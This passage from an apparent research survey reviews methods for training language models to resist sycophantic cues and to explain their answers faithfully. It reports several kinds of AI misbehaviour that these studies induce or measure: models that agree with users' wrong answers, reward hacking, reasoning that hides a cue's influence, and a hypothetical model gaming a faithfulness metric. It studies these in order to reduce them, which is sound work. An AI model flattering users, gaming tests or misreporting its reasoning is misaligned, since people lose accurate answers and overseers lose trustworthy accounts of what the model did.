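The effect on other cues was much weaker, and some became more persuasive. With BCT, misleading arguments changed 74% of Llama's correct answers, up from 51%. RMCT did best, but part of its advantage on Gemma came from a preference for answer D. RMCT-trained Gemma answered D to 54% of questions without any cue, which made it less likely to follow cues that named other letters. After a correction for this preference, RMCT's advantage over BCT on the other cues mostly disappeared on Gemma but remained clear on Llama.

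To compare correct and wrong cues, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly on its own, both before and after training. They added either a cue that named the correct answer or a cue that named another wrong one. These are the percentages of questions on which the model followed the cue, before and after training:

| Training | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
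|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| AttCT | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| RMCT | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

Every method reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones. The original models followed most cues and hardly distinguished correct ones from wrong ones, while the trained models ignored most cues. The training therefore did not destroy an existing ability to tell them apart.

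### Why the loss rewards ignoring every cue

None of the four objectives uses the correct answer. Each compares the model's behaviour with and without the cue, so the surest way to minimise it is to behave as if the cue were absent. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and a user names the correct answer to 8 of the questions it would get wrong. A model that followed the user on only those 8 would get 68 right. A consistency loss would penalise all 8 changes, so it would be lower for the model that gets 60.

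BCT can train a model to reject correct answers, because the model's uncued answer becomes the training target even when it is wrong and the cue is right. This happened for 144 of Gemma's 239 correct cues and 114 of Llama's. The training data also gave little reason to follow the user's suggestions, which were right only 20% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses among four options.

Gupta and colleagues therefore tried targets that depend on whether the cue is right. One version of BCT applied Bayes' rule as in the example above, assuming a fixed reliability for the user. Another used the correct labels to keep the model's own answer where it was right, replace a wrong answer when the cue named the correct one, and discard the remaining examples. With the label-based version, Gemma's rate of following correct cues fell by 24 percentage points instead of 38, averaged over several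 cue positions, but its rate of following wrong cues also fell by less (23 points instead of 30). The Bayesian version also made both reductions smaller, and neither version made either model selective.

One difficulty is that a cue's wording doesn't show whether it is right. To follow only correct cues, a model has to check them against what it can work out about the question, which small models that answer with a single letter have little opportunity to do. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach by Qian Wang and others, who used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers. Their models continued to benefit from correct cues. But this approach needs labels, so it loses one of the main advantages of consistency training.

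### Moving the cue

In the next test, the same cues appeared at four places in the prompt. The table shows how much of Llama's wrong-cue following each method removed, and negative numbers mean that the model followed wrong cues more often than before:

| Training | Before the question (%) | Just before the options (%) | Just after the options (%) | End of prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
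| ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| AttCT | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| RMCT | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

Only RMCT worked reasonably well at all four cue positions. On Gemma, every method reduced wrong-cue following by more than 90% when the cue came before the question, but by less than 40% when it came at the end of the prompt. Cues near the end are more persuasive to begin with, but that doesn't explain the pattern, because ACT's effect also varied by position among cues that the original Llama followed about equally often. It reduced cue following by 82% when these cues came before the options and by 17% when they came after.

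For ACT and AttCT, a likely reason is that a transformer reads text in order. A cue at the front can change how the model processes the question and the options, and these two losses train it to process them as if the cue were absent. A cue at the end comes too late to affect that processing and acts mainly on the last few tokens, where the model produces its answer.

Training on varied positions helps, but it can weaken the effect at some positions. With BCT and cues at all four places, the reduction for cues at the end of the prompt rose from 18% to 93% on Gemma and from −21% to 55% on Llama. On Llama, however, the reduction for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%. The added variety did not make the model more selective about which cues to follow. Chua and colleagues' original version of BCT already varied the cue's position, so fixing it in this comparison puts BCT at a disadvantage.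 Gupta and colleagues fixed the position so that ACT's loss would cover the whole question.

### What changes inside the model

Earlier work by Gupta and colleagues had identified a circuit, a small set of attention heads that carry the influence of cues to the answer. "Reader" heads take information from the cued letter, and "writer" heads pass much of its effect on to the output. To see whether consistency training removes this circuit, the researchers took the errors that cues still caused after training, patched the circuit's heads with activations from the plain prompt, and counted how many answers became correct.

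Patching corrected between 60% and 91% of these errors, depending on the model and the method. In the original models, it had corrected 82% on Gemma and 65% on Llama. Patching randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The circuit therefore still works after training. But the test covers only cases in which the cue still misleads the model, so it can't show how training prevented the other errors.

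The researchers copied attention weights from a trained model into the original model, one block of layers at a time. With ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced about half to three quarters of the corrections, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. These methods seem to reduce how much information about the cue reaches the circuit, and leave the circuit itself in place. With BCT on Llama, the layers after the circuit also mattered, and copying them reproduced about a quarter of the corrections. Copying attention weights cannot test RMCT, which changes other weights as well.

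Other evidence suggests that BCT works differently from the methods that match internal activations. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT increased the distance between activations on the two prompts, while ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. Gautam and colleagues measured the average change each method makes to a model's activations and found that ACT and AttCT changed them in similar directions, while BCT changed them in a different direction. This difference is compatible with the finding about the circuit, since different changes to a model can weaken the same pathway.

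Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored came true. They made no prediction about the comparison of correct and wrong cues on the same questions, but they had correctly predicted that all four methods would make models follow correct cues less. They studied only two small models, and BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before answering. When they ran RMCT with its original settings and had the model reason before answering, cues had less effect than before training, but the improvement was much smaller than Imran and colleagues had recorded. They also cite Tang and Khanna, who found that training much like BCT made two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models agree less with users who were right. The reduced use of correct cues is therefore probably not limited to small models.

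### Models that are already sycophantic

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when a model already has a fault. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to create 108 faulty ones, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT.

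To produce sycophancy, researchers trained models on conversations in which a user always correctly states the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirms it. The models then also confirmed wrong answers, such as 14 for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 (it is 7). Consistency training usually made the sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in 12% to 42% of the runs, whereas a neutral method would reduce it in about half. The same training usually reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task, and had little consistent effect on models that had learned a shortcut for rating restaurant reviews. These results reflect how often a fault grew or shrank, not by how much.

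Several of the seven methods generate a few answers to the same prompt and train on the one with the highest score, which may be the probability the model assigns to the answer. Africa and Mani prove that this makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the program picks the best of three. If sycophantic answers always score higher than honest ones, it picks a sycophantic answer unless all three are honest, so 94% of its picks are sycophantic (1 − 0.4³). If honest answers always score higher, it picks a sycophantic answer only when all three are sycophantic, so the share falls to 22% (0.6³).

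In their experiments, however, fine-tuning a model on its own answers without any selection explained much of the reduction in the other faults. Selection was not the main cause of most changes, though selection and revision of answers did contribute to the growth in sycophancy. Gupta and colleagues found something similar on Gemma, where training on uncued prompts and the model's own answers to them was enough to achieve two thirds of BCT's effect on the trained cue. On Llama, the same training slightly increased cue following. Studies of consistency training therefore need a control of this kind to separate the effect of matching two prompts from the effect of further training.

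The growth in sycophancy is easiest to explain for methods that never remove the user's opinion from the prompt. A model that agrees with the user in all its answers to a prompt is perfectly consistent. BCT and ACT use a prompt without the opinion, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

### The case for self-consistency

Pres and colleagues nevertheless argue that consistency should become a general training objective for language models. Developers usually specify the right behaviour one prompt at a time and treat sycophancy, contradictions and sensitivity to wording as separate problems, each with its own data. Pres and colleagues see them all as failures in how a model's answers relate to one another. They add that these problems persist even though developers have nearly exhausted the supply of public text, so more data of the same kind is unlikely to solve them.

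Their proposal is to maximise

ordinary training objective + λ × average consistency score

where the score might be 0 for answers that fit together and −1 for answers that do not. The relation doesn't have to be invariance. If a model judges a statement to be true, it should judge any statement that contradicts it to be false, which Pres and colleagues treat as a form of equivariance. A model that learns a new fact should then also change its answers to related questions.

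They acknowledge Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can amplify sycophancy. They keep the ordinary objective in the sum to prevent trivial solutions, but it also has to supply the facts. If a model accepts both "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is the capital of Australia", a consistency score penalises the contradiction but improves equally whichever statement the model gives up.

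## Can language models be trained to explain their answers faithfully?

Designers can train a model to report a cue's influence instead of training it to ignore the cue. If a user's opinion changed the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the opinion, even if the model keeps following such opinions. The explanation may be the step-by-step reasoning the model writes before its answer or a justification it writes afterwards.

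Written explanations are hard to supervise because no fixed text is correct for a given question. Suppose two models both answer B after a user suggests B. Without the suggestion, one would still have answered B and the other would have answered C. The explanation "I chose B because you suggested it" is true only for the second model, but an annotator who sees only the question and the answer cannot tell the two apart. The correct explanation can also change during training, because training changes how the model behaves. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) concludes that correct explanations prepared for one model cannot be reused for other models or later stages of training.

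### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Researchers can instead judge an explanation by its counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who has read the explanation can predict the model's answer to a changed input. Suppose a model answers that dogs shouldn't eat grapes, and explains that dogs can't digest fruit. A reader would expect it to warn against apples too. If the model answers that apples are fine, the explanation was misleading. If it warns against apples, the explanation passes the test, even though dogs can digest fruit.

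Readers can predict some answers without an explanation, so a high score may only mean that the model is predictable. Suppose a reader who sees only the model's original answers predicts 70% of its answers to changed inputs, and a reader who also sees the explanations predicts 80%. The explanations add 10 percentage points. If training raises both figures to 90%, the model has become easier to predict, but its explanations no longer help readers predict its answers.

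### Counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use this test as a training signal. A second language model, the simulator, takes the place of the reader. Training has five steps. The program carries out the first once and repeats the other four in each round:

1. The program pairs each question with a changed version. In the main experiments, the original question contains a cue, such as the user's opinion or a fake answer key, and the changed version leaves it out.
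2. The model answers both versions, writing its reasoning first.
3. The simulator reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts the model's answer to the changed version. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If the reasoning is unfaithful, a copy of the model from before training rewrites it to state how the cue affected the answer. The copy makes up to ten attempts, stopping when the simulator predicts correctly.
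5. The program trains the model to produce the faithful responses and avoid the unfaithful ones.

A response consists of the reasoning and the answer. The loss in the last step is contrastive:

−R log(probability of the faithful response) − λR log(1 − probability of the unfaithful response)

Hase and Potts set λ to 0.4, though values between 0.1 and 1 gave similar results in early tests. The weight R is 5 when a simulator given the reasoning and one given only the answer differ in whether they predict correctly. The second term would be almost zero if the program applied it to a whole response, because any exact text of a hundred words or more has a tiny probability.

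This loss does not require the model to ignore cues. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model's reasoning mentioned her opinion but did not present it as a reason for the answer. It treated the act as minor and answered "no". After training, the model reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and that it would answer "yes", but would adjust to her view. It still answered "no", but a reader could now predict its answer when the opinion was absent, which was "yes".

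### How well the simulator detects cues

Hase and Potts measured how well the simulator detected whether a cue had changed the answer. Their score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the simulator classified as influenced and the share of uninfluenced answers that it classified as uninfluenced. A simulator that labels every answer uninfluenced scores zero.

With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this score rose by 31 to 48 points on four collections of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the simulator recognised rose from 12% to 87%, with less than 3% false alarms. Those rates imply a gain of almost 60 points, however, so they do not quite match the reported range. The table shows scores for other models, all of which trained on MMLU questions:

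| Model | Test questions and cues | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MMLU | 51.0 | 79.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | School science | 54.7 | 89.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Everyday ethics | 35.8 | 63.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medical exams | 24.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues for an answer | 34 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues against an answer | 53 | 57 |

The training carried over to new subjects and to six kinds of cue that the researchers had kept out of it. It hardly helped with cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. The model fitted its training examples of these cues perfectly but did not give faithful reasoning on new questions. Hase and Potts suggest that this may reflect language models' known difficulties with negation.

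Asking for faithful reasoning was much less effective than training for it. The best prompt, which described the simulation test to Qwen3-235B, raised the score by 11 points, compared with 36 for training. Rewriting the reasoning also worked better than reinforcement learning alone, which can only reward faithful reasoning that the model happens to produce. With rewriting, gpt-oss-120b reached 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On new kinds of cue, the final scores were 81% with rewriting and about 67% with reinforcement learning.

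### Better reasoning or more predictable answers

The second simulator, which sees only the original answer, helps distinguish between the two explanations for these gains. On the four collections with cues, its score stayed about the same during training. The effects of the cues had not become easier to guess from the answers, so the improvement must come from the reasoning.

Training could still have changed how often the model followed cues. Hase and Potts report that a weight R above 5 can make a model follow cues more often, because large weights apply mostly to examples where a cue changed the answer. A lower weight can make the model follow cues less often while the simulator becomes more accurate. They chose 5 because it kept the cues' influence roughly constant in large models.

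The comparison of simulators doesn't show whether training changed how the model reaches its answers. Training on rewritten reasoning can do this because the reasoning comes before the answer. In the donut example, the model may have learned to describe something it already did, or it may have learned a new procedure of working out its own answer and then deferring to the user. Its reasoning would be faithful in both cases, but it would describe how the original model worked only in the first.

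In another version of the training, a language model wrote the changed questions, for instance by asking about the "least" instead of the "most". The gains were small. The reasoning's contribution to the simulator's accuracy rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on logic questions and to 3.0 on one of the ethics collections. On the other ethics collection and the law questions, accuracy rose because the answers became more predictable. Accuracy did not improve on MMLU.

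A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why these gains were small. They moved the cue from the original question to the changed one, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue would affect its answer. An explanation of ordinary length cannot cover every possible change to a question, so the trained model could only guess which cue to discuss. An explanation about fake answer keys, for example, does not help a reader predict the effect of a professor's opinion.

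### Rewarding accurate mentions

Cheah and colleagues trained models to explain answers they had already given. The researchers inserted a random word or someone's opinion into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. Suppose a question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers "to be helpful". If inserting "secretly" before "stayed late" changes the answer to "to take credit", the explanation should mention "secretly".

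The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that had not, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions in the training data had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would receive an average reward of 0.5.

To measure faithfulness, Cheah and colleagues calculated the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. On balanced data, a model that mentions 80% of the influential insertions and 20% of the others has a correlation of 0.6. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on questions about logic and social situations. When the insertions were random words, training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen.

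They also used ordinary supervised training to teach models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to detect influential insertions but usually still left them out when explaining an answer in their own words.

The reported correlations for opinions are less reliable. They are identical for the yes-or-no task and the written explanations, at 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, which suggests a copying error. The highest figure for new tasks, 0.691, is also the same for both kinds of training. Transfer between kinds of insertion was weak. Llama reached 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, but training on opinions did not transfer to random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

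Another problem is that Cheah and colleagues used only the original model to determine which insertions were influential. These labels could become outdated as training changed the model. They acknowledge that some of the gain might come from the model's answers moving towards the old labels, which would make its behaviour fit the explanations without improving them.

They also describe the final test in two incompatible ways. In one passage, it compares explanations with the trained model's current decisions, and in another, with the original model's decisions. If the test used the original decisions, the behaviour being explained did not change, so the gain must come from changes in the explanations. But the explanations would then describe the original model and might not fit the trained one. Recalculating the trained model's decisions and reporting how many had changed would resolve this.

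### Learning from constructed explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built target explanations from the model's own behaviour. They masked each word of a text in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's answer fell. The word whose masking caused the largest fall became the explanation. If the model classes "I hate waking up early" as negative, that word might be "hate". Doi and colleagues call these explanations pseudo-faithful because they are more likely to pass a test of faithfulness but may not describe everything that influenced the model.

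Researchers trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, an open chat model, to explain their answers in one of three styles: naming the important word, masking it in the text, or replacing it to reverse the answer. An explanation passed the faithfulness test if making the corresponding edit changed the model's answer. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of tweets, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and sort news by topic.

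The pass rate rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. When models named the word that decided a tweet's sentiment, the rate rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to 26% for the larger one. Often no single word can change the answer, which limits how high these rates can go. In a sample of tweets, the constructed explanations passed only 34% and 30% of the time, and with two possible answers, no other choice of word could have done better. The trained models therefore came fairly close to the maximum.

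Training models to name the important words transferred best to new tasks. After this training on tweets, the larger model's pass rate rose by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 points on news. Models trained to mask or replace important words struggled on new tasks. Within the same task, however, training in one style often improved the others. For example, a model trained to name important words also became better at masking or replacing them.

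The test cannot fully separate better explanations from less stable answers. If a model changes its answer whenever any word is removed, every word it names will pass. Training sometimes made the models worse at the task. With one of the styles, accuracy on news fell from 75% to 53% for the smaller model and from 82% to 60% for the larger one, although Doi and colleagues report no significant drop. Less accurate models may also be less certain, which would make their answers easier to change. Masking a random word and counting how often the answer changes would show how much this instability contributes to the test results.

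As a control, training models on the correct answers without explanations rarely improved the pass rate and often lowered it, so practice on the task does not explain the gains. But such practice may have made the models more confident and their answers harder to change, so this control doesn't replace a test with random words.

### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Designers can also change how a model reaches its answers so that its written steps matter more. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, do this by corrupting the reasoning during training. The model first writes its steps, for instance "20 − 8 = 12". A small editing model changes something important, such as the minus sign to a plus. If a checking program confirms that the steps are now invalid, the model predicts the answer again from the altered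 steps. The loss is

task loss − λ × KL divergence between the two answer distributions

Because of the minus sign, training rewards the model for changing its answer when the steps are altered. Suppose the model gives 12 a probability of 0.9 with the original steps. If the probability is still 0.9 with the altered steps, the divergence is zero. If it falls to 0.1, the divergence is about 1.76, treating all other answers as a single alternative. The divergence has no upper limit, so λ has to balance it against the task loss. Akter and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

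They measure faithfulness as the percentage of correctly answered questions on which corrupting the reasoning changes the answer. For Llama 2 13B, this percentage rose from 22.4% to 85.1% on school mathematics, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.5%. Faithfulness also rose from 25.1% to 84.6% on questions that require combining facts from several documents, and from 28.7% to 67.3% on biomedical questions.

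This measure counts the same changes that the loss rewards, so the gains mainly show that training achieved its objective. A model could score 100% without using its reasoning to find answers. It could work out the answer directly from the question, check the written steps for errors, and change its answer whenever it finds one. Akter and colleagues also ran a comparison meant to rule out such gaming, but it used the same score.

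Two of their other tests provide somewhat more independent evidence. The first used kinds of corruption absent from training. A model trained on altered arithmetic signs changed its answer for 71.4% of altered comparisons, compared with 12.3% for a model with ordinary training. The second used paraphrases, which should not change the answer. On the biomedical questions, the share of answers that stayed the same rose from 65.8% to 86.2%, so the model had not simply become unstable. But the error-checking model described above could also pass both tests.

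A better test would check whether the new answer follows from the altered steps. Akter and colleagues give one example in which it does. When "20 − 8" becomes "20 + 8", their trained model answers 28, while a standard model still answers 12. Reporting how often this happens across the test set would show whether the model follows its written steps or merely reacts to errors. They promised to release their code once the paper is accepted, which would let others run this check.

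Even if the model follows its steps, this training makes its behaviour fit the explanation and does not reveal why the original model answered as it did. It may also make the model less robust, because the loss penalises it for correcting an error, such as a wrong sign, and still reaching the right answer.

### Effects on accuracy

In these experiments, counterfactual simulation training typically changed accuracy by only one or two points. After training on school science, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on a harder set of science questions went from 90.2% to 90.1%. Hase and Potts did not train for correct answers at the same time, and expect that doing so would remove the small losses.

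In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) studied self-rationalisation, in which a model is trained to produce a label and a written explanation together. They trained two open models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, on either sentence pairs with explanations written by people or factual claims with explanations generated by GPT-3. To measure accuracy on unfamiliar data, they then tested the models on 19 other data sets, which covered sentence pairs, fact-checking and errors in summaries.

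A few examples were often enough. OLMo, trained on 128 fact-checking examples per label, had the highest average F1 score for its labels (63.2%). When it trained on all the human explanations instead, people's ratings of its explanations fell from 0.64 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that so much training on one source made the model forget more general skills.

Their comparisons did not include models trained on the same labels without explanations, so the results don't show whether explaining made the predicted labels more accurate. The researchers cite a 2022 study by Alexis Ross, Matthew Peters and Ana Marasović, which found that self-rationalisation made models more robust to misleading cues when training data were scarce.

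Yang and colleagues also found that models that predicted labels more accurately tended to write better explanations, but part of this link comes from how the explanations were scored. The automatic score was based on whether each explanation justified the correct label, so it measured plausibility and correctness rather than faithfulness. If a model wrongly answers that two sentences contradict each other, for example, even an accurate explanation of how it reached that answer gets a low score.

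Human reasons improved accuracy more clearly in a study of reward models. A reward model judges other models' responses, and developers use its judgements to train them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained reward models to list their reasons before choosing the better of two responses. They broke human annotators' explanations into separate points, and another language model matched these points with the reward model's reasons. The training reward was

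rationale score × outcome score

The outcome score is 1 if the model chooses the response that people preferred, and 0 otherwise. The rationale score depends on how many human reasons the model finds and how early it lists them. Each time the model lists a matching reason, the fraction of its reasons so far that match is added to a total, which is then divided by the number of human reasons. Suppose annotators gave four reasons, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. The score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the matches came first and second, it would be 0.5.

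A reward model trained this way scored 87.1% on one test and 82% on another, 3 and 7 points higher than one trained on outcomes alone. Wang and colleagues used this reward model to train another language model, whose performance on creative writing improved by 7%. The reward model's agreement with human reasons rose from 25% to 37%, whereas training on outcomes alone reduced it. The annotators' reasons evidently contained useful information that their choices did not.

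Agreement with human reasons is a form of plausibility, so it doesn't show that the reward model used the reasons it listed. In one example, a user asks for advertisements of no more than 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini choose the same response, but o3's explanation is that the other response exceeds the limit, while o3-mini's is about emojis and formatting. A counterfactual test could shorten the rejected advertisements to fit the limit and leave everything else unchanged. If o3's preference did not weaken at all, the limit probably had little to do with its choice.
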